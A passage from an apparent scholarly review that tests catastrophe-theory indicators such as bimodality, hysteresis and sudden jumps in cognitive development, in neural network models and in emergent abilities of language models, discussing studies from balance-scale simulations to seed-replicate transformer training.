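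They added a little random noise to the input of each unit, so that the network could answer the same item differently on two occasions. They also let the network's attention to weight and to distance change from item to item. Each dimension has a gain, a number that multiplies the input to that dimension's hidden units. With a high gain on distance, a given difference in distance has a larger effect on the output. Both gains start at 1 in every session.

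The network gets no feedback on whether it is right, so the gains change in response to its own answers. Suppose the two outputs are 0.83 and 0.21, which means "left side down". The pure form of that answer would be 1 and 0. Schapiro and McClelland treated the gap between the actual outputs and the pure form as an error and adjusted both gains to reduce it. For an answer of "balance", the pure form is 0.5 and 0.5. The adjustment therefore makes the network's latest answer more definite, whether or not it is correct.

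Thirty networks were trained, and each was tested at the same 56 epochs, giving 1,680 sessions. Scores again had two peaks, and the two previously missing flags now appeared. Divergence was absent, as it was in the children. The table compares the results on the hysteresis test.

| Pattern | Children (314) | Original network (560 sessions) | With noise and changing gain (1,680 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
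| Hysteresis | 7 (2.2%) | 0 | 34 (2.0%) |
| Sudden jump, with no return | 26 (8.3%) | 0 | 87 (5.2%) |
| Maxwell | 11 (3.5%) | 91 (16.3%) | 92 (5.5%) |
| None of these, and not the same answer throughout | 50 (15.9%) | not reported | 115 (6.8%) |

The networks closely matched the children in hysteresis, and for both, the most jumps came at a distance difference of two. On the control series, where the distance stayed the same, the networks produced only one hysteresis pattern and seven jumps. From pretest to posttest, the networks' scores rose in 15% of sessions and fell in 6%, while 31% of the children improved and 10% got worse.

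Schapiro and McClelland concede that a few children change more than the model does. Of the children who began with a Rule I score of one on the pretest, 13% reached a Rule II score of four on the posttest, compared with 7 of 533 network sessions, or 1.3%. Five children first answered correctly at a distance difference of four and then stayed correct as the difference decreased to one. None of the 1,680 sessions showed this pattern, although about 27 would have at the children's rate. Adding more noise made scores vary more but did not produce more changes from one to four.

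Schapiro and McClelland reply that such large changes were rare in children too, and that the model does sometimes make a large change between pretest and posttest. This is a fair reply for most children. But the large changes matter most for the dispute, because a cusp would explain them easily and small adjustments to attention do not. Schapiro and McClelland also accept that some children may use explicit rules.

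The close match in the other patterns is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from one of several versions of the model that were tried, with the others reported in an appendix. In one of those, the connections themselves changed during the test in response to the network's answers. This version produced many hysteresis patterns and jumps, but its scores fell from pretest to posttest. The greater distance was on one side in the pretest and the hysteresis test and on the other in the posttest, so the network had learned to favour a side. A bias learned during the test can evidently produce hysteresis patterns.

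Another version, which also learned during the test, had four input units instead of 20, with higher activation for more weights or greater distance. Its scores had a much deeper gap between the two peaks than the children's, often with no scores of two. A gap that looks like strong inaccessibility may therefore reflect how a model represents the numbers one to five.

### Noise alone, or a second stable state?

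Noise alone could produce most of the hysteresis patterns and jumps in the model. In 27 of the 34 hysteresis patterns, the switch back came just one step lower than the switch up. In 82 of the 87 jumps, the network was wrong on the first item, where the difference was one, and right on every later item, including the last, where the difference was again one. Each of these sessions differs from a Maxwell pattern or a perfect score by a single answer.

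If a network with fixed gain is close to the boundary between "balance" and the right answer at a difference of one, noise determines each answer separately. As with children who have no memory of earlier items, reversed patterns should then be just as common, so there should have been about 109 of them. The last row of the table contains 115 sessions, so it could include that many. The improvement from pretest to posttest shows that the changing gain had some effect, because noise alone would have lowered scores about as often as it raised them. Measuring how much of the hysteresis the changing gain caused would require running the model with noise and a fixed gain.

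The changing gain can certainly cause hysteresis without any noise, as a reduced version of the model shows. Let D be the difference in distance, g the gain on distance, and

y = 1/(1 + exp(−0.3gD))

the output for the correct side. The answer is right if y is above 2/3, and "balance" otherwise. After each item, g changes by 0.3D(t − y), where t is 1 after a right answer and 0.5 after "balance". The value 0.3 stands for a network partway through learning about distance.

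| Difference in distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain before the item | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Output y | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answer | balance | balance | right | right | right | right | balance |

The network switches to the right answer at a difference of three and is still right at two when the difference decreases again. If the gain stayed at 1, it would be right only at three and four, which is the Maxwell pattern.

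The reduced model also has two stable ways of answering the same item. If the item with a difference of three were presented repeatedly, the model's answer would come to depend on whether the gain started above or below 0.77. Below that value, each "balance" answer lowers the gain and makes the next one more certain, while above it, each right answer raises the gain. The connections and the item are identical in both cases, so this is bistability by the usual definition. The flag therefore reflects a real property of the model, even though every quantity in the model changes by small steps.

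The model still differs from a cusp. In a cusp, the lower valley disappears once the control variable has gone far enough. In the network, "balance" stays stable however large the difference in distance, and the network switches only because the difference grows faster than the gain can fall. If each item appeared three times in a row, the gain would have dropped to 0.71 by the time the difference reached three, and the network would answer "balance" throughout. A noise-free cusp would still show a hysteresis loop in a series that changed this slowly. Giving children the same repeated series could test whether they behave like the cusp or like this model.

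### What the model implies for the flags

Schapiro and McClelland argue that incremental change can produce all four flags found in children, so the flags are not good evidence of a discontinuity. They do not think their model makes a true jump, because most of its improvements were partial, its hysteresis loops were narrow, and its jumps came at small differences in distance, as they would in a network already somewhat sensitive to distance.

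Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Jansen and van der Maas wanted to know whether the step from Rule I to Rule II is a jump between stable states. Schapiro and McClelland mainly wanted to know whether children's knowledge consists of separate rules or graded sensitivities. A system can have both graded knowledge and two stable states, as the reduced model does. It can also use distance in an all-or-nothing way without always showing hysteresis, as the computer model by van Rijn and colleagues does. In both models, using distance once makes its use more likely on the next item. Researchers can use hysteresis to detect this self-reinforcement, but not to determine whether the underlying knowledge consists of rules.

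The more serious problem for Jansen and van der Maas is that hysteresis during a test may not reflect how an ability developed. In Schapiro and McClelland's simulations, the noise and the changing gain operated only during the test, and the gain returned to 1 before the next session. Training was gradual, as in the original network. Hysteresis appeared when the gain could change but not when it was fixed, so it depended on what happened during the test and not on how the network had learned to use distance over many epochs. A child's hysteresis over nine items may likewise come from a tendency to repeat an answer that has just worked, while the child's ability to notice distance has been growing smoothly for a year.

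The flags could still be useful for studying development, but a researcher would have to look for them in whatever changes over months, which in these simulations is the connection strengths. The training varies only in amount, and training time, like age, is not a control variable. A plateau followed by a steep rise over epochs is therefore not evidence of a second stable state, as the two-connection chain shows.

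### Networks that can jump

Small changes in connection strengths can lead to a true jump if activation flows in loops. Take a single unit that feeds its own activity x back to itself through a connection of strength w, while also receiving an outside input I. It comes to rest where

x = tanh(wx + I),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. If w is below 1, there is one resting state for every input. If w is 2, there are two stable states whenever I lies between −0.53 and 0.53, and the unit jumps when the input leaves that range. For small x, the equation is approximately

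x³ − 3(w − 1)x − 3I = 0,

which is the cusp equation with a = 3(w − 1) and b = 3I. The connection strength is the splitting variable. If learning raised w gradually from 0.5 to 2, a unit that had responded smoothly to its input would begin to show jumps and hysteresis. Schapiro and McClelland mention loops of this kind, and inhibition between units, as possible ways to get larger jumps from small adjustments.

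The chapter *Modelling cognitive developmental transitions in neural networks* makes a similar argument for recurrent networks, in which activation can spread in all directions. Its example uses adaptive resonance theory, a family of networks that sort patterns into categories without being given the right answers. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) studied one of these networks in more detail in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*.

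They began with a biological model by Van Ooyen and colleagues, in which eight excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron grow connections to their neighbours. The strength of the connection between two neurons is proportional to the overlap between the areas their branches cover. As the branches spread, the average connection strength rises gradually, but at one point the neurons' average activity jumps to a much higher level. The jump occurs because the lower stable state merges with an unstable one and vanishes, as at the fold lines of the cusp.

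Raijmakers and Molenaar then varied the range of inhibition in the part of their own network that stores categories, a group of 25 units that excite and inhibit one another. With long-range inhibition, only one unit stays active and represents the category. With shorter-range inhibition, several units stay active together. Fold bifurcations, the points at which a stable state appears or disappears, separate these patterns of activity. With short-range inhibition, the network learned four input patterns, using six or seven active units for each. The two most similar patterns shared five of their seven units, so the stored categories now reflected how similar the patterns were.

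This matters to Raijmakers and Molenaar because the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can only recombine concepts the learner already has, and that anything more powerful must come from added resources. They reply that a bifurcation could give a network a new kind of representation without adding units or parameters. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown this. They would need to show that the new representations are more powerful than the old ones, and that the range of inhibition changes as part of the network's own growth. In their simulation the range was fixed throughout learning, so they compared different networks on either side of a bifurcation and did not move a single network across it.

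They also knew of no network model of a developmental transition that included such a bifurcation. They call building one that learns a realistic task this way "extremely difficult", because a system near a bifurcation is unstable. Their four patterns are much simpler than the balance scale task, which they think requires higher-order rules that most networks handle poorly.

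## Motor skills, analogies, first grammar and false belief

Outside conservation and the balance scale, the most extensive test of the flags in children used analogies. A typical item shows a small triangle, a large triangle and a small circle, and the child has to draw the missing figure, a large circle. In 1987, Patricia Alexander and colleagues found that children who do badly tend to choose something that resembles the third figure, while those who do well look for the relation between the first two figures and apply it to the third.

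### Two rules for solving analogies

If every child follows one rule or the other, scores should have two peaks. Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom (1997), in *Detecting bimodality in the analogical reasoning performance of elementary school children*, looked for two peaks in the scores of 478 children aged 5 to 11. Four samples of children gave six sets of scores, and the researchers fitted mixtures of one, two and three binomial distributions to each set. The table shows the results for two groups and the number of groups favored by the AIC, a criterion similar to the BIC.

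| Data set | Children | Items right, low group | Items right, high group | Share in high group | Groups favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 2, 4 and 6 | 222 | 11% | 80% | 74% | three |
| Kindergarten to grade 2 | 101 | 7% | 58% | 34% | three |
| Grades 2 to 4, standard instructions | 59 | 48% | 76% | 46% | two |
| Grades 2 to 4, thinking aloud | 60 | 43% | 75% | 79% | two |
| Grades 2 and 4, first test | 36 | 19% | 82% | 78% | three |
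| Same children, a week later | 36 | 32% | 87% | 87% | two or three |

Two groups always fitted much better than one. Hosenfeld and colleagues also counted the three-group results as support for a change of rule, because they were mainly looking for departures from a single group. Counting every result with more than one group as support makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. Hosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that there may be three real groups, because some children who know the right rule can't keep track of the harder items. The samples combined children from several grades, so some of the groups may partly reflect age differences.

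Hosenfeld and colleagues said they would accept bimodality only if the fitted curve had two clear peaks, and in the third sample it doesn't. For the children with standard instructions, the fitted mixture predicts 6.8 children with a score of eight, 6.5 with nine and 7.0 with eleven, so the curve is almost flat across those scores. For the children who thought aloud, the curve has only one peak. The observed scores show two peaks in both groups, but with about 60 children spread over 16 possible scores, a dip of a few children between the peaks could easily be due to chance.

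Hosenfeld and colleagues also saw a hint of divergence in this sample, because the two peaks were clearer among the children who thought aloud. But raising the splitting variable should push the two states further apart, and the success rates of the two groups hardly changed. Instead, the share of children in the high group rose from 46% to 79%. In the cusp model, a rise in the normal variable would have this effect, because it would move children from the lower state to the upper one.

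The children's comments are more direct evidence of their rules. The 46 high scorers described the full relation between the two pairs on 30% of items, compared with 17% for the 12 low scorers. This supports the view that the two groups reasoned differently, but not that children switch cleanly from one rule to another, because the low scorers described the full relation 30 times and only the link between the third figure and their answer 29 times.

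In *Indicators of discontinuous change in the development of analogical reasoning* (1997), the same team followed 80 individual children aged 6 to 8, who took the test eight times in six months. The team tested for five flags and reported some evidence for each, with strong evidence for bimodality and weaker evidence for inaccessibility. The transitional children's scores jumped, and near the jump these children temporarily answered less consistently and more slowly. The team interpreted the inconsistency as anomalous variance and the slower answers as critical slowing down. They did not test for hysteresis, divergence or divergence of linear response.

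The tests were nearly four weeks apart, compared with three in the conservation study, so a smooth improvement over a month could look like a jump. The solution times are a kind of evidence that the conservation study lacked. The slowdown was temporary, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the better rule always takes longer to apply. However, a new rule may be slow only until the child has practised it. Solution time may also not reflect recovery time.

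Later work suggests that two states may be too few. *Learning to solve figural matrix analogies* reports on 388 children aged 4 to 10 who solved analogies before and after training. The analysis found five phases, from copying a figure to advanced analogical reasoning, and children did not pass through them in a fixed order. Working memory, a candidate control variable, was related to a child's initial phase but not to the speed or path of the child's later changes. This is a problem for a model in which growing memory capacity drives the jump, though the training may have driven these changes.

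Two peaks can also persist when nobody is in transition. Hosenfeld and colleagues mention a 1993 study of spatial tasks in which Thomas and Lohaus found two groups among adults as well as children. For analogies, Hosenfeld and colleagues expected a single peak in toddlers and another single peak in adolescents. Testing those ages would be a simple way to check whether the two peaks belong to a developmental transition. In *Analysis of qualitatively different learning forms*, Schmittmann planned to study a similar question about learning in general, using mixture analysis and other flags to find out whether people learn to discriminate between objects in two distinct ways or along a continuum.

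### Reaching and grasping

Infants reach for objects before they can grasp them. Wimmers, Savelsbergh and colleagues (1994), in *Are There Phase Transitions in the Development of Eye-Hand Coordination?*, watched one boy every week from 8 to 24 weeks of age, except for one week when he was ill. In each of the 16 sessions, they held out a small wooden rod at several angles and recorded whether he reached for it and whether he grasped it.

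The boy first grasped the rod at 13 weeks, and grasping became much more frequent between weeks 15 and 16. Wimmers and colleagues fitted a straight line and a step at that point, as van der Maas and Molenaar had done for conservation. The line and step together explained 84% of the variance, and only the step was significant. As in the conservation analysis, the researchers placed the step where the data rose most, which weakens the test. The boy had also been grasping for about three weeks by then, so the ability did not appear all at once.

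Wimmers and colleagues also reported bimodality, because reaching with and without grasping existed side by side. But they had sorted every reach into one category or the other, so the scoring could not detect anything in between. Zahler and Sussmann's objection about attack and flight applies here too. As evidence of anomalous variance, Wimmers and colleagues showed that the frequency of open-handed reaching varied more between weeks 12 and 16 than from week 18 on. But one behaviour was replacing another during those earlier weeks, and any trend, smooth or sudden, increases the variance. They presented the results as preliminary and did not test hysteresis, though they explained how to do so if the ratio of muscle to fat in the arm is a control variable.

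Wimmers and colleagues' larger study, *A Developmental Transition in Prehension Modeled as a Cusp Catastrophe* (1998), tested 58 infants once each, at ages from 60 to 408 days. They counted how often each infant reached for nine detachable balls with and without grasping, then fitted a cusp model with eight body measurements as possible control variables. The cusp model fitted significantly better than a linear regression, and they report that it also had a better AIC than a logistic curve. Arm weight and arm circumference contributed significantly, mainly to the normal variable.

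These are among the few control variables measured in research on the flags, but 58 infants is a small sample for fitting a cusp, and few of them were likely to be in transition. If the change takes each infant three weeks and the ages were spread evenly, only three or four would have been in the middle of it. Arm weight also increases with age. Infants who develop smoothly but start at different ages could produce the same result, as the simulated children did.

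Arm weight is a more useful control variable than a child's cognitive capacity because an experimenter can change it. Adding small weights to an infant's wrist one at a time, then removing them the same way, would move the variable in both directions within a few minutes. An infant in the bifurcation set should stop grasping when the arm reaches a certain weight and start again only at a lower one.

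Butcher and Kalverboer, in *A phase transition in infants' ability to disengage visual attention*, studied a different early skill, looking away from one thing to look at another. All 16 infants they followed moved rapidly from rarely looking away to doing so often and flexibly, but the infants differed in when the change began and how smooth it was. Butcher and Kalverboer found clear anomalous variance, and tentative evidence for bimodality and inaccessibility. They could not tell whether the change was a jump or rapid growth, so they did not claim a discontinuous transition.

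### Function words in early speech

Young children's first sentences consist mostly of nouns and verbs. Words such as "the", "in" and "she" come later. Linguists call these closed-class words because a language rarely gains new ones. Ruhland and van Geert (1998), in *Jumping into syntax*, argued that these words enter a child's speech through a transition. Recordings of natural speech suit this question better than most test scores, because the share of utterances with a closed-class word can take almost any value and researchers can record the same child many times.

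However, variance is hard to interpret in such data. Suppose a girl produces 100 utterances per session, and each one independently has the same chance of containing a closed-class word. When that chance is 5%, the variance of her count from session to session is 4.75. At 50% it is 25, and at 90% it is 9. The variance therefore rises fivefold and then drops, as it might around a jump, even if the chance climbs slowly and smoothly from month to month. Only variance above these values would count as anomalous.

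Raijmakers and Molenaar cite a 1987 work by Dromi as evidence for a bifurcation in language development. Dromi's work appeared five years before psychologists began using catastrophe flags, so it cannot have been designed to test for them.

### Learning a new rhythm with two hands

The theory is on firmer ground with finger movements than with reasoning, because researchers have an equation for the behaviour and can measure its terms. When people move both index fingers rhythmically, two patterns are easy, moving them together and moving them in alternation. The behaviour variable is relative phase, φ, the lag between the fingers as a fraction of a full cycle. It is 0° when they move together and 180° when they alternate. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz proposed in 1985 that it moves downhill in the landscape

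V = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ.

Alternation is stable only while a is less than 4b, because a small disturbance at 180° decays at the rate 4b − a. Moving the fingers faster corresponds to raising a relative to b. Above about 2.2 cycles per second, only moving the fingers together remains stable, and people who began by alternating switch to it. Kelso and colleagues found that fluctuations increase before this switch, as the theory predicts. When they disturbed the movement slightly, the fingers also took longer to return to their pattern as the switch approached. This is critical slowing down as the theory defines it, and it is much better evidence than slow answers to test items.

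The equation does not describe a cusp, though. The valley at 0° never disappears, because its recovery rate, 4b + a, is always positive. Nothing forces the person back to alternation when they slow down again, so there is only one forced jump, whereas a cusp has two.

Zanone and Kelso (1992) studied what happens when people learn an initially unstable pattern in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*. Five adults practised moving their fingers a quarter of a cycle (90°) apart, guided by two flashing lights. They had up to 15 practice trials a day for five days, with feedback after each. Up to four times a day, the researchers checked which patterns were stable by asking for phases from 0° to 180° in 15° steps, without feedback. They repeated this check a week later.

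On average, participants reached 90° within about two days. By the fifth day, 90° was attracting nearby phases, so participants asked for 75° or 105° tended to produce something closer to 90°. The new pattern was still there a week later. Unlike a learning curve, these checks show what happens to the old patterns while the new one develops.

Zanone and Kelso modelled the learning by adding a term to the landscape, −c cos((φ − 90°)/2), where c is the strength of the pull towards the required phase. With a and b both set to 1, as in their illustration, the valley near 180° merges with a ridge and disappears when c reaches about 7. A gradually strengthening memory could therefore cause a true jump. But with these values the landscape never has more than two valleys, while at least three of the five participants ended with three stable patterns, at 0°, 90° and 180°. The model explains how learning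 can destabilise an old pattern better than it explains how a new one forms beside it.

Participants also differed in ways the average doesn't show. One started with only the two usual patterns and acquired a third at 90°, apparently during the second day. Another already had a stable pattern at about 115°, and practice moved it to 90°. Two more had a middle pattern at the start. For these three, learning began by adjusting an existing pattern, so the clearest case of a new stable pattern comes from one person.

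The fifth participant provided the best evidence for bistability. In some of the 20-second trials, this person's fingers stayed near 90° for four or five seconds, jumped to about 180°, stayed there for a while and then jumped back. The required phase never changed, and intermediate phases were rare. Bimodality and inaccessibility therefore appeared in a single person under constant conditions, on a continuous scale, so neither differences between people nor the scoring can explain them.

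Zanone and Kelso did not test for hysteresis. They always raised the required phase from 0° to 180°, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how strongly 0° seemed to attract nearby phases. Repeating the series from 180° down to 0° would have shown whether people switch patterns at different points in the two directions.

### Moving the control both ways

Hysteresis is easiest to test when the control variable is a property of a picture. In one display, two dots appear at opposite corners of an invisible rectangle, then vanish as two more appear at the other corners, and the cycle repeats. Observers see the dots move either horizontally or vertically, though nothing moves. They usually see the shorter path, so making the rectangle taller favors horizontal motion. The experimenter can stretch the rectangle and shrink it again within seconds.

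Hock, Kelso and Schöner (1993) reported hysteresis with such displays in *Bistability and hysteresis in the organization of apparent motion patterns*. Observers tended to keep seeing the motion they had started with, so the switch came at different proportions depending on the direction of the sweep. Ploeger, van der Maas and Hartelman (2002) applied the cusp model to these switches in *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion*. The task avoids most of the problems of the clay experiment, because adults don't outgrow the ambiguity and an experimenter can repeat the sweep many times at different speeds. Observers might still just be slow to report a change they have already seen, but slower sweeps could test this.

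In many experiments, people choose whether to answer carefully or guess. Dutilh, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2011) proposed in *A Phase Transition Model for the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Response Time Experiments* that these are two stable states. Most models of response time assume instead that people give up accuracy little by little as time pressure grows. Dutilh and colleagues gradually changed the rewards for speed and accuracy, and found the hysteresis that their model predicts.

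In a second experiment, Dutilh and colleagues asked people to aim for a level of accuracy between guessing and careful answering. If the trade-off were continuous, people could answer at a medium speed. If there are only two states, someone who wants to be right 75% of the time on a two-choice task has to guess on about half the trials and answer carefully on the rest, which gives two peaks in the response times. Dutilh and colleagues found two peaks. The hysteresis is more informative, because an older model in which people mix guesses with careful answers also predicts two peaks but does not predict a loop. However, the loop might have appeared because participants were slow to react to the changing rewards.

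### False belief and the mirror test

In the standard false-belief task, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Most three-year-olds name the place where the object is now, and most five-year-olds name the place where the character left it. As with conservation, the younger children do worse than they would by guessing.

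Baker, Leslie and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind task*, tested 52 children repeatedly between the ages of three and five. They used each child's right and wrong answers to judge whether the success rate had changed and, if so, when it most likely did. The children varied widely, and some showed no change. Baker and colleagues concluded that there was little support for sudden changes in competence.

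This analysis tests for only one flag, the sudden jump, and is more convincing when it doesn't find one. A change point in a child's record doesn't show that the change was sudden, because gradual improvement can produce one too. Suppose a child's chance of success rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 20 tests. A model with a single step in the middle, from 25% to 75%, would typically make the child's answers about 14 times as probable as a model with no change. The straight line, the true model, would make them only about 3.5 times as probable as the step model.

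These results don't rule out a cusp either. Children could take a route around the cusp point, or noise could move them back and forth between two stable answers for months. To distinguish this switching from gradual improvement, researchers could ask several equivalent false-belief questions in each session. A child who switches between two states should get nearly all of them wrong on some days and nearly all right on others, while a child who improves gradually should have many mixed days. Researchers could also test for hysteresis by making the object's new location more and more obvious, then less and less.

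Mirror self-recognition is harder to study in this way. In the usual test, a researcher puts a mark on a toddler's face and sees whether the child touches it when looking in a mirror. The child either passes or fails, so the results will fall into two categories however the underlying ability develops. A first success at 18 months, however abrupt, is therefore not evidence for or against bimodality or inaccessibility.

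## Sudden gains on AI benchmarks

Pass-or-fail scoring causes the same difficulty in AI research, where benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) usually mark each answer as right or wrong. The difficulty became important with language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. A model's loss, its average error in these predictions, falls smoothly as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models beyond a certain size suddenly did much better.

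Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, but PaLM beat chance at 540 billion. These thresholds are now out of date, and Wei and colleagues never considered them fixed, since better data can make an ability appear in a smaller model.

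"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes these sudden gains as a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. This looser sense of the term does not require two stable states.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how the benchmarks are scored. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and it earns credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.11 when p is 0.8, 0.35 when p is 0.9 and 0.90 when p is 0.99. Raising accuracy on each step by 19 percentage points, from 0.8 to 0.99, therefore raises the score by about 80 points.

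The table shows the effect across a range of model sizes. It assumes that the loss on a step halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

| Relative size | Loss per step | Steps right out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 14% |
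| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% |

On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and appear to lack the ability, although it gets nearly half the steps right. The last column rises steeply, but this is an acceleration rather than a jump, because each model size has only one success rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also deliberately produced jumps in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

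Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there. The significance of this figure depends on how many of the tasks used those two measures. More convincingly, jumps by LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

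The argument is limited because the p¹⁰ formula assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they are not. If a model gets either all ten steps right or all ten wrong, its score is p, so a jump in the score is a jump in p. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they leave open whether language models can have real ones.

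### Jumps that survive a change of measure

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Wei and colleagues discussed the scoring problem in 2022 and replied that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get completely right. But multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since the mark changes from zero to one when the right option becomes the most probable. Wei and colleagues' own check also partly supports the objection, because on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved among small models while the scores stayed near chance.

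The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which the scoring explanation seems to fail, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticises the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps, which divides the range of scores by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of only 8.5, below the cutoff for a jump. The value also depends on the number of models, so eleven models whose scores rise in equal steps get 10, and the formula rates this steady rise as more abrupt than a jump of 70 points. The 92% figure comes from Wei's hand-made list, so it does not depend on this formula.

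Another reply is that networks below a certain size cannot do some tasks at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve with too few layers. This is a good argument against treating every jump as a scoring artefact, but it does not make the jump a catastrophe. Layers come in whole numbers, so adding one changes the network's structure abruptly, as adding a unit does in cascade-correlation.

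Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested saved checkpoints on 12 tasks. On each task, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which used exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

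This threshold also appeared under continuous measures, so scoring alone does not explain it. On the exam questions, the average probability that models gave the right option stayed at chance until about the same loss. The Brier score had improved earlier, but no further than 0.75, the score a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

But the curve only bends at a loss of 2.2, and scores climb gradually from there. If two stable states existed at the same loss, models that reached it by different routes could have had very different scores, but these models did not. This is weak evidence against a second stable state, because Du and colleagues trained only one model of each of the three sizes, and their 28 smaller models stayed near chance on these four tasks. Experimenters also don't set loss directly, since it results from training.

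### Hundreds of runs at the same size

Training a large model is too expensive to repeat many times, so most scaling curves show one run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used smaller models and repeated the training with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

| Task | Models | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
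| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | Transformers with 1 to 12 layers | 200 |
| Counting in sequences of length 60 after training on up to 30 | Transformers with 1 to 8 layers | 250 |
| Turning statements into questions | Transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, partly reset | 80, or 20 in an additional test |

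On the addition task, every run failed at the smallest sizes. With the width fixed, once the models had at least three layers, the runs split into two clusters according to whether they could add the longer numbers. As Zhao and colleagues increased the size further, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did those runs' average accuracy. The most common score jumped when successful runs began to outnumber failed ones. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably get a score close to the most common one, and therefore see a jump.

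On the counting task, scores rose abruptly with network size under one seed and almost linearly under another. The average score also fell and then rose again as the networks became wider, because the share of successful runs did the same, even though scores among the successful runs kept improving.

The question task most resembles the balance scale, because models can follow either of two rules. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A model with a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Both rules fit all the questions in the training data, but a model that follows the simpler one scores 0% on the test, like a child using Rule I on distance items. Zhao and colleagues varied what share of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule. When 10% did, some runs scored 0% and others 80% to 100%.

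With 90% of such sentences, the three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. This resembles divergence, with depth as the splitting variable, because one intermediate state gives way to two extreme ones. But depth changes in whole layers, and Zhao and colleagues compared separate networks rather than following nearly identical ones as their depth increased.

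For the exam, they reset the final attention layer and the output layer of the Qwen models, then trained them on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, some scored near 0% and others 25% or more, and above 20%, nearly all scored around 25% or higher. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the models near 0% had failed to learn the answer format. The gap between the two clusters of scores therefore mainly reflects whether a model gives a valid answer, and is a poor measure of its knowledge.

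### Testing for two peaks

Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the clusters. For addition, they took the largest token loss in each answer, because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and averaged these losses over the test. This measure is continuous, but the runs still formed two clusters. For the exam and question tasks, they used the loss on the right answer and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the data's distribution and the closest single-peaked distribution. The test rejected a single peak for the smaller exam model trained with 10% exam questions (p < 0.001) and for the question task.

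This test suits the problem better than the mixture analysis Hosenfeld and colleagues used for analogies, because two groups can fit the data better than one even when the data don't have two peaks. The number of peaks can still depend on the scale, as in Hartelman and Molenaar's example, but the clusters on the question task correspond to two different rules, so the scale probably didn't create them.

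Zhao and colleagues also found that the distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had only one peak, so the runs had not simply split into generally good and generally bad models.

These experiments establish bimodality more convincingly than the studies of children do, because the replicates shared the same size, training data and length of training, while children of the same age can differ in many ways. The gap on the question task also gives some support for inaccessibility, although nobody placed a model in the gap to see whether its score would move out of it. Zhao and colleagues did not test for hysteresis, critical slowing down, divergence of linear response or anomalous variance. The sudden jump also remains untested as a flag, because the jumps they report are between models of different sizes.

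### Failed runs and late runs

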